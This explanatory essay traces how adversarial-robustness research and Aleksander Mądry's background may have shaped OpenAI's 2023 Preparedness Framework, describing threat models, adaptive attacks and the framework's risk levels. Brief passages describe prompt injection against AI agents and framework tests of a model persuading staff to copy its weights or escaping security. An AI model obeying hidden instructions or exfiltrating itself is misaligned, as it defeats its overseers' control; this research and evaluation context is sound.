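# Academic robustness thinking in the design of OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework

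## What do robustness researchers mean by a threat model and a worst case?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model performs when an adversary chooses its inputs, within stated limits. Research on it grew up around image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "panda" or "stop sign", and has since spread to language models. One of the field's best-known figures, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. In December of that year, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (Beta), a plan for measuring whether its most capable models pose catastrophic risks and for holding them back if they do. Judging whether the field's habits of thought shaped the plan requires knowing what those habits are, and they are still easiest to learn from image classifiers.

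### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The same change can also fool a different network trained on different data. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that has been slightly altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever, who both co-wrote the paper, were later among OpenAI's founders, so people at the company knew the idea long before Mądry arrived.

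The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, labelled correctly. Each value in the image was moved by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the network now labelled the panda a "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes in reproducing the picture.

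They explain this with simple arithmetic. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, then shifting each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each shift is negligible, but a photograph can have over a hundred thousand input values, so the total change can be large. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A tester who tries random disturbances will therefore tend to conclude that the model is fine.

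### Average and worst case

A toy example shows how far average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ. Suppose a classifier is tested on five images, each in twenty versions (the original and nineteen slightly altered copies). It gets every version of one image right, and for each of the other four images it fails on exactly one altered copy. It is right on 96 of the 100 pictures, so its average accuracy is 96%. If an adversary can pick which version of each image to submit, the classifier fails on four of the five images, and its worst-case accuracy is 20%.

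Real gaps can be wider. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on adversarial versions of them.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails. An adversary who is looking for the failure might find it, and if a strong adversary looks hard and finds nothing, that is decent evidence that unforeseen accidents are unlikely too.

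Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case into a single objective. Written out for a collection of $N$ images, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The attacker may make any alteration $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ is larger when the network's answer is worse. For a given network and image, the attacker finds the permitted alteration that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the defender chooses $\theta$ to make this largest loss, averaged over images, as small as possible (the outer minimum).

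The formula is useful because it covers a whole class of attacks instead of a list of known ones. If its value is close to zero, nothing in $\mathcal{S}$ will reliably fool the network, whoever devises it. Mądry and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about minimising the maximum risk in 1945.

The formula takes the worst case over alterations to each image, but averages the results over images. Anyone worried about a single disastrous output would want the maximum over images as well, which is not what "worst case" usually means in this literature.

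### Threat models

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing $\mathcal{S}$, which defines what the adversary may do. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning until that is decided. Carlini and colleagues, in guidelines that Mądry co-wrote, call the full set of decisions about the adversary a threat model, which covers its goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Some attackers are satisfied with any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to label a malicious program as harmless and has no use for a detector that labels a harmless program as malicious.

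A threat model defines the adversary's capabilities by limiting what the adversary can change. For images, the common limit is that no pixel's value may change by more than a small amount. Some limit is necessary because an attacker who can rewrite the network's weights, or replace the image with a different one, can defeat every defence.

Under the guidelines, the defender should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, and may keep secret only something small and replaceable, as a cryptographer keeps a key. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and query the model.

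A threat model matters even to researchers with no interest in security, because it makes a claim falsifiable. Suppose a team says its network withstands changes up to a certain size, measured in a certain way. Someone who breaks the network with a different sort of change has learnt something useful but has not refuted the claim. Without the stated limit, nobody could tell whether the result refuted it.

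### Adaptive attacks

Once researchers have built a defence, they are supposed to "completely switch their frame of mind", in the words of Carlini and colleagues, and try as hard as they can to break it. Running existing attacks is a weak test, because those attacks were tuned to other defences. The researchers need an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. Some defences scramble this signal without removing the adversarial examples. The usual attack then fails, and researchers often mistake that failure for robustness. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the signal by querying the network and observing its outputs, or by optimising a different loss.

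By 2020 nearly everyone in the field accepted this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), again including Mądry, report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to almost all. To find out whether the defences had improved, they selected thirteen from recent leading conferences, covering a variety of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen teams that had proposed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not answer.

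The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried and used only well-known tools. The defenders had often borrowed an "adaptive" attack from an earlier paper without asking what would defeat their own design. These capable researchers knew the rule and said they had followed it, but they were still wrong, which is an uncomfortable result for any organisation that tests its own safeguards.

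### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Testing harder helps, but it cannot settle the matter. Call a network's true robust accuracy the share of images that it gets right under every permitted alteration. Any actual attack searches only some of those alterations. An image that the attack breaks is certainly breakable; an image that survives may fall to a better attack tomorrow. Hence

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any particular attack}.$$

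The figures in Mądry and colleagues' paper show the bound coming down. Their ordinary digit classifier, with no defence, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. Their hardened network did far better and kept 95.6% against a one-step attack. An attack of forty small steps brought that to 93.2%, a hundred steps to 91.8%, and a hundred steps restarted from twenty random points to 89.3%. The hardened network was the same throughout. Only the search had improved, and nothing in those numbers guarantees that 89.3% is the floor. (The same reasoning carries over to a language model that fails a test of dangerous ability: a better prompt might have got more out of it.)

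An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe both bounds in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, but they measure the damage an attacker can do, so the bounds are reversed. An attack shows that at least a certain amount of damage is possible, and a proof shows that no more than a certain amount is. The gap between the two bounds is large, and computing the exact answer is intractable for most networks of practical size. Proofs also cover only the specific inputs that somebody checked.

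Instead, researchers let other people attack their defences. Mądry and colleagues put their code online and invited the public to attack their networks. Carlini and colleagues ask everyone who publishes a defence to release both the code and the trained model, because in one round of attacks on published defences, the attackers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them. A defence that has withstood years of public attempts to lower its score has earned some confidence, and much more than one that only its authors have tested.

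### Does anyone actually attack like this?

A threat model can be precise without describing any real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found the same rules in well over fifty recent papers, with an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a compelling one.

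The usual motivating example in those papers was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Real attackers behave differently from those in the papers. Spammers design their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match will crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate it.

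Gilmer and colleagues also point to an attack that needs no skill, which is to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. They also tested Mądry's hardened digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken under the threat model it was designed for. When they let the attacker alter background pixels while leaving the digit readable, its accuracy dropped to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, typically within six tries.

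Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with part of it in the paper itself. Goodfellow argued that the number of inputs a model gets wrong is mostly irrelevant, and that a security engineer should ask whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably, and carry over to other models. Gradient-based attacks do well on all three criteria. How much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for a defense depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison Goodfellow cites, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the specified method appeared at least 7.1% of the time.

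Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, replied the following year. They conceded that the small-change threat model is "highly limited" but defended it as a screening test, because a network that fails when the attacker can change the image only slightly will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom. They added that worst-case testing has uses outside security, such as measuring how far machine vision still is from human vision.

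The reply is sound within its limits, but it concedes the main point to anyone whose purpose is protection. We learn little about real attackers from a passed screening test unless somebody has worked out who they are and what they would do, so Gilmer's demand is the relevant one for a policy on catastrophic misuse.

### Where the field stands in 2026

The field has made measurable progress on its most widely used test, CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Mądry's 2017 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the paper. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which covers 186 hardened models, reports that the most robust model on the public leaderboard RobustBench now scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. The leaderboard's standard attack is also stronger than the one from 2017. Still, after nine years the best model gets about a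 quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale. Judging by its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) finds that the vulnerability is still common. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a flawed attack test can invalidate the guarantees based on it, and offers a leaderboard that ranks the attacks.

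Threat models and worst cases are harder to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the reasons in *Position*, whose subtitle says that adversarial machine learning for language models is not making any progress. "Harmful output" has no formal definition, so whether an attack has succeeded is a matter of judgement. The attacker can type anything, so there is no natural counterpart to the small-change limit. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Newer models resist the typical attack better, but Rando and colleagues see barely any improvement in the worst case. Schwinn and colleagues fear a repeat of the old cycle in which defences were published and quickly refuted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports this concern with adaptive attacks that get past language-model defences.

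Researchers have, however, changed their view on whether adaptive attacks can be automated. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues said flatly that nobody could automate them. In March 2025 Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents the papers and code of real published defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. A year later *Claudini* (2026) proposed attacks by AI research agents as the minimum that any new defence should survive.

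OpenAI has since gone much further. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model and a population of defending models that train against one another. This is recognisably the 2017 min-max game, played with language models. The attacker's main task is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The explicit threat model lets the attacker alter one search result or a few unprivileged files, see part of the defender's session, and make a limited number of queries. The trained attacker found more working attacks than human testers, although a year earlier both Rando's and Schwinn's groups had described humans as the stronger attackers. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

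So robustness methods are plainly at work inside OpenAI in 2026. That is no evidence about who or what shaped a policy document in 2023. Nor do the field's habits belong to it alone, since it took much of its method from cryptography, computer security and statistics. If one of them turns up in the framework, it may have come from any of those places. With that caution, four habits are worth looking for:

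1. Name the adversary. Before testing, state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and make it an attacker who might exist.
2. Score the worst case. Report the most damaging result that anyone found, and treat it as a limit that a better attack could still push further.
3. Attack your own defence. Build the attack for that defence in particular, and try to make the defence fail.
4. Publish a measurable benchmark. Release enough for strangers to rerun the test and bring the score down.

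## How did an MIT robustness professor come to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team?

Mądry came to machine learning after more than a decade in theoretical computer science. He received his doctorate from MIT in 2011, spent a year at Microsoft Research New England, taught at EPFL in Switzerland until early 2015, and then joined MIT's faculty. Almost all the work from before 2018 that he lists on his MIT homepage is theory.

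Theorists were grading algorithms by their worst case long before anyone attacked an image classifier. In 2011 Mądry and three co-authors won a best paper award for work on the k-server problem, in which an algorithm sends a fixed number of servers to requests that arrive one at a time, without knowing where the next request will be. An algorithm that makes random choices is $c$-competitive if, for every possible sequence of requests $\sigma$,

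$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(\sigma)] \;\le\; c\cdot \text{OPT}(\sigma) + b$$

Here $\text{OPT}(\sigma)$ is the lowest cost achievable by someone who knew the whole sequence in advance, and $b$ is a constant. The inequality has to hold for every sequence, so theorists usually imagine an adversary choosing the requests. Mądry could therefore have contributed a worst-case rule to the 2023 framework without drawing on robustness research.

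Mądry described his work on machine learning in similar terms. In Robohub's *3Q*, an interview from his MIT years, he said researchers had until recently found even average-case performance a major challenge. The next hurdle was worst-case performance, which most of his research addressed.

By 2023 that research had moved well beyond small changes to pixels. His group had studied flaws in benchmarks, classifiers that rely on the background of a picture, and ways to debug a trained network. In slides for a talk at NIST, the US standards agency, Madry listed the three failures that worried him most: adversarial examples, poisoned training data, and models that break when their inputs differ from the training data. He also directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-led its AI Policy Forum. His witness biography for the House of Representatives in March 2023, *Dr. Aleksander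 Mądry, MIT*, describes research on machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective".

Before OpenAI hired Mądry, at least one funder thought his work might help reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on those dangers, recommended $1.43 million over three years for his research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

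### Joining OpenAI, May 2023

Mądry joined OpenAI in May 2023, on leave from MIT. Accounts differ on what job he took. The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) summarizes a report by The Information that he formed a team to mitigate AI risks some time after he arrived. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats* quotes TechCrunch, which said that, according to his LinkedIn profile, he had been "head of Preparedness" since May.

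The Information's version is more likely, because people often put their current title on LinkedIn next to the date they joined a company, and OpenAI was still calling the team new in October. If that is right, OpenAI gave the job to someone who had already worked at the company for several months and may have helped create the role, rather than recruiting a head of Preparedness from MIT.

Mądry explained the move to the Washington Post in December 2023, in a story the Indianapolis Business Journal ran as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. He said he wanted to shape how AI affects society, so "why not go to a company that is actually doing it?" That reason isn't specific to robustness research, but it fits what he had been saying at MIT. In *Doing machine learning the right way*, an MIT CSAIL profile written soon after he got tenure, he said he wanted society to "truly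 embrace machine learning", which would require models that people could use safely and reliably.

Mądry also had a friend at the company, Jakub Pachocki, who was OpenAI's director of research in 2023 and had worked on the same problems in algorithm theory. In the Polish interview *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (roughly, "The inner monologue of our machines! My path"), Pachocki (2025) recalled that the two spent a lot of time together while Pachocki was at Harvard. Both were unhappy with deep learning's weak theoretical foundations and wondered whether they could build a better theory. Pachocki then left for OpenAI. He did not say in the interview that he recruited Mądry, so the friendship is only a plausible route into the company.

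### The October announcement

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, ahead of the UK government's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* gave the team the job of evaluating and red teaming the company's frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The team was also to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" setting out how OpenAI would test models, what protective steps it would take and who would oversee them. This policy became the 2023 framework.

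In its update for the summit, OpenAI said it was creating the new team because of the potential misuse of increasingly capable models. Preparedness was therefore mainly concerned with adversaries who would use a model to attack someone else, whereas the research that made Mądry known deals with adversaries who attack the model itself.

DIGIT reported that OpenAI advertised two jobs on the team, for a research engineer and a researcher on national security threats. OpenAI also launched a public challenge, offering $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten people with the best ideas about catastrophic misuse. It planned to look for recruits among the top entrants.

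Hundreds of people entered, in half a dozen languages. OpenAI graded the entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage, and later published nine of the winning ideas. One was to cause a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another was to interfere with the doses of patients' medicines. Judging by their titles, only one of the nine, on prompt injection, was about attacking a model. About 70% of all entrants stressed the use of models for persuasion, which was already on OpenAI's list of risks.

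Mądry told the Washington Post that he was looking for people who see a set of rules and wonder how to subvert it, and who ask themselves, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" This resembles the advice in robustness research that defenders should try to break their own work. A security engineer hiring penetration testers might say the same. The team was also recruiting national security experts from outside AI and had opened discussions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees nuclear technology.

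### Resignation and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the next day, Mądry had resigned, along with Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, a researcher at OpenAI for seven years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman quits*. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Mądry came back with him.

The episode is a little at odds with the framework OpenAI published less than four weeks later, which let the board reverse a decision by the chief executive to release a model. Mądry, who may have been the framework's main author, had just quit after the board dismissed Altman. He told the Washington Post that, despite the "turbulence", he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously. By then, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman had stepped down.

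### Three appearances in December

Mądry spoke publicly about the framework several times that month, and these occasions are the best evidence of how he himself understood the project.

On 6 December he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and people from the AI industry, academia and civil society. In his written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said the framework was still in development. He credited much of OpenAI's understanding of AI safety to "iterative deployment", which means carefully releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from how people misuse them. He wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and data-driven predictions. The statement does not contain the words "robustness" or "adversarial".

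They are also missing from the transcript of a talk dated 9 December, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In the talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) said the company was finalising the framework. He listed "facts and science" and "paranoia" among his guiding principles. He warned that a team that carefully checks whatever comes naturally to it may still be missing something important. He was strictest about reassuring results, saying that anyone who declares that a risk is not yet real had "better be very confident" of their grounds.

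That is very similar to the lesson robustness researchers learned from broken defences, that a failed attack proves little. But Mądry did not trace it to their work. He recommended iterative deployment for finding dangers nobody had thought of, because the public would come up with uses that no group of clever people in a room would imagine. He did draw on his experience as an academic when he supported a suggestion from the audience that the field needed a peer-reviewed conference.

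OpenAI published the framework on 18 December 2023. "We really need to have science," Mądry said that day, in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). He presented the project as an effort to bring measurement to a subject that had too little of it. A robustness researcher would certainly want that, as would most other scientists.

### Why did OpenAI choose him?

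In its announcement, OpenAI described the team as "Led by Aleksander Madry" but did not explain why it chose him. No known statement by the company or Mądry ties the choice to his robustness research.

His research probably played a part. He was a prominent expert on how machine learning systems fail, and the company needed someone to study how its systems might cause disasters. But he also had experience of AI policy, was already on the staff, and knew the director of research well. Any of these could have been enough, and the public record does not show which mattered most. Someone with robustness training was therefore in charge while the framework took shape, but whether that training affected the text depends partly on who wrote the document.

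### Who wrote the framework?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is 27 pages long and has no byline, list of contributors or thanks to individuals. The nearest thing to an acknowledgement is a sentence recognising other organisations for work that includes publishing responsible scaling policies, which are developers' public commitments to match safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach.

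Mądry gave the most direct account of the drafting in an interview on the day of publication, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*. He said he and his team had come up with the details over the past couple of months, with feedback from others at OpenAI. He also said the guidelines formalised many processes that the company had already followed when evaluating earlier models. OpenAI was red teaming its models and publishing safety reports on them before the Preparedness team existed, so some of what looks like Mądry's contribution may be older practice written down.

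The team was small. Its early members included Tejal Patwardhan and Kevin Liu, and in the December talk Mądry mentioned a "Todor" and a "Kevin" as recent hires. The team's first big study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came out six weeks after the framework. Its authors include Patwardhan, Liu and Todor Markov, according to OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Analysis of "Building an early warning system"*. Judging by who was on the team, these three are the likeliest co-authors of the framework's technical parts, but nobody has publicly credited them with any particular passage.

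Mądry claimed much less credit for the governance part of the document, which set out who decides what. He said in the December talk that "the whole company took part in shaping" it. The Safety Advisory Group, which would advise on safety decisions, was to include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams.

Mądry's Senate statement shows that most of the framework's structure was in place by 6 December. The statement lists the five main elements in their final order. In it, Mądry told the senators that the framework "distills our latest learnings on how to best achieve safe development and deployment", and the same words appear in the introduction to the published version. The statement is vaguer about the limits on risky models, mentioning only "thresholds that trigger changes" to OpenAI's processes. The text published twelve days later named the risk level at which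 deployment would stop and the level at which development would stop. Mądry had therefore put his name to some of the framework's language by early December, but he may not have written it, because companies often draft such statements for their executives.

People have received more public credit for the 2025 revision. Yonadav Shavit, a member of OpenAI's policy staff, helped write it, according to his MATS profile, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was "really closely involved" in preparing the revision. Candela was one of two executives who took over the team in July 2024, when Altman moved Mądry to a research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024).

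The only evidence of how the 2023 text was written is Mądry's own remarks. If they are accurate, his background is most likely to have influenced the parts on how to test a model and grade the result, which he and a handful of colleagues worked out in about two months. It is much less likely to have influenced the governance rules, where he was one of many contributors.

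## What did the December 2023 framework say?

The 2023 framework was a set of if-then rules. OpenAI would test its most capable models for a few kinds of dangerous ability, grade the results, and use the grades to decide whether it could release a model or go on developing it. OpenAI listed five elements:

1. Track catastrophic risk by testing models, and forecast how the risk will grow.
2. Keep searching for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody has identified yet.
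3. Set safety baselines, which are rules that tie the grades to limits on release, development and security.
4. Give the Preparedness team the daily work of testing, forecasting and reporting.
5. Create a Safety Advisory Group to advise the people who decide.

The framework called a risk catastrophic if it could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. This covered threats to humanity's survival and much smaller disasters. OpenAI put no number on "many" and set no minimum probability, so the definition only established which kinds of harm counted. The grades were meant to show how close a particular model was to causing such harm.

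### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI graded models in four Tracked Risk Categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy. Persuasion included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, adapt and do AI research. OpenAI called the four categories a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and admitted the list was almost certainly incomplete.

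Each category had four levels. "Low" meant that the category was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" was the highest level of concern. For cybersecurity, the levels were:

- Low: the model helps attackers, if at all, only with work other than programming, such as translation or picking out useful facts from confidential documents. It cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack.
- Medium: the model makes attackers markedly more productive, for example by saving them more than a factor of two in time, at key tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack, moving through a network or staying hidden.
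- High: with the help of software tools, the model can find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and demonstrate how to exploit them, without human help. A model also rates high if it can carry out a whole operation alone when someone gives it a detailed strategy.
- Critical: with tools, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in all software projects, without human help. A model also rates critical if it needs only a general goal to invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems.

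OpenAI gave a reason for each level, usually based on what currently holds attackers back. Few people have the skill to carry out cyberattacks, which they learn from experience, so a model that speeds up or automates the work is at least a medium risk. Attackers can already buy minor software flaws cheaply, so a model that finds more of them removes no real obstacle. A method of breaking into an iPhone without its owner tapping anything is rare and valuable, and a model that could produce one would help attackers of many skill levels. At the critical level, a single attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

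On the CBRN scale, a model rates low if it is about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium if it gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. In persuasion, a model rates low if it is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and medium if it matches an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. In autonomy, a model rates low if it takes single steps when told to. It rates medium if it can either string steps together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server, or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project.

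The upper two levels matter most, because they trigger most of the restrictions:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | An expert could use the model to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could use it to create a CBRN threat. | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all could create a known one, or the model could do all the engineering or synthesis itself once connected to equipment. |
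| Persuasion | The model's content is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". | The model's content could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. |
| Model autonomy | The model can do new, open-ended machine learning work on a real production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards improving itself. | The model can survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit with minimal instruction, or escape past current security, or do AI research with no human involvement. |

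Most of these definitions leave a lot to judgement. The four scales contain only two numerical thresholds, both given as examples: the twofold time saving in cybersecurity and, at the critical level of autonomy, a twofold gain in computing efficiency that the model discovers by itself. OpenAI described its estimates of the levels from medium to critical as "speculative" and said it would refine them as research progressed.

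### The scorecard

The grades went on a scorecard with a row for each category and separate columns for risk before and after OpenAI applied safety measures to a model, called pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on both versions, preparing the model specially for each harmful task so that it could measure the "worst known case".

The pre-mitigation grade determined how well OpenAI had to guard a model, because a thief might be able to strip out its safety measures. The post-mitigation grade determined whether OpenAI could release the model, because customers would use it with those measures in place.

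The document contains a sample scorecard with invented results. The hypothetical model rates medium in persuasion and autonomy before mitigation, and low in every category afterwards. A fifth row covers unknown unknowns, where the model rates low both before and after mitigation. OpenAI did not explain how to rate risks that have not been identified.

The example tests are more informative than the grades. In one, trained biologists write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others also using a GPT model. The difference in their success is the model's uplift, or how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with existing resources. Other tests check whether a model can persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location, or break through the defences around those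 weights on its own. Many of the results are placeholders such as "X%", and the rest are invented.

OpenAI had therefore adopted a grading system without publishing any grades, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI preparedness framework* (2023), a post on the LessWrong forum. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, guessed some grades for GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. On a scale from 1 for low to 4 for critical, he gave it 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. He used decimals because he worried that OpenAI might treat a model at 2.9 as safely "medium" when it was almost "high".

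Grades go out of date as models improve. OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, and again whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method needs half the computation to reach the same performance, using it with the same amount of computation as before doubles effective compute.

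Anthropic, a rival developer that had published its own policy in September, had committed to testing at every fourfold increase in compute. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI's rule requires four tests, one at each doubling, while Anthropic's requires two. The non-profit SaferAI thought the difference important. Its feedback to OpenAI, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, cited research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. This ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might appear over a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests.

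Anthropic had safeguards that OpenAI lacked, though. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning slightly below the level of ability that worried it, in case a model reached that level between tests. OpenAI promised forecasts but no such margin. SaferAI pointed out that Anthropic also planned to retest every three months, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after training ends.

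### Three safety baselines

The scorecard had consequences through three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines:

- Security: if a model reaches high or critical before mitigation in any category, OpenAI must strengthen its security enough to prevent theft.
- Deployment: OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or below in every category after mitigation.
- Development: OpenAI may develop a model further only if it rates high or below in every category after mitigation.

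The worst category decides. If the levels run from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and $s_c$ is a model's post-mitigation level in category $c$, then

$$\text{release only if}\;\max_c s_c \le 2, \qquad \text{develop further only if}\;\max_c s_c \le 3$$

A model that rated low in three categories and high in the fourth could not be released. OpenAI said this rule would "err on the side of safety", since a model's abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve together.

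Another drawback of taking the maximum is that a model just below the high level in all four categories passes. SaferAI argued that such a model might be more dangerous than one slightly above that level in only one category. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that the categories were likely to interact, but the rules don't account for this.

OpenAI could still release a model that rated high or even critical before mitigation. For example, if safety measures brought a model's cybersecurity rating down from critical to medium, OpenAI could release it, provided that security was tight enough and there was "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* wrongly reported that OpenAI would not release any model that scored high before mitigation or medium after it.

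A model's rating therefore depended heavily on what counted as mitigation. OpenAI mentioned training a model to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, and restricting access to trusted users. Because restricted access counted, OpenAI could lower a model's rating without changing the model.

The rules also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a risk level, so it didn't have to wait for a bad test result. Even when the development rule stopped all other work on a model, OpenAI could continue work that made it safer. OpenAI wrote that pausing would be a "last resort".

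"Deployment" meant release for use outside the company. Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic's policy also covered internal use. This difference mattered most for autonomy, because a model that could improve AI systems would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside an AI company. Stein-Perlman also asked what would happen if OpenAI had to share a model with Microsoft, its largest investor, and Microsoft released it.

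The security rule was the vaguest of the three. OpenAI said that it "might" restrict access to a short list of people, run the model only in controlled environments and give security higher priority. Mowshowitz objected to the word "might". SaferAI proposed a standard that an outsider could check, which was that nobody, including a government willing to spend billions, should be able to steal a high-rated model.

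### Who decides

Under the framework, the Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The advisory group assessed the evidence and recommended what to do, with its chair settling any disagreement. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board could reverse. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a fast-track review.

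OpenAI stated that leadership could make decisions without the advisory group, so the group could not "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the group's chair and members in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year.

The same procedure governed changes to the framework itself. Any team could propose a new threshold, and the chief executive could approve it unless the board objected. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the equivalent policy.

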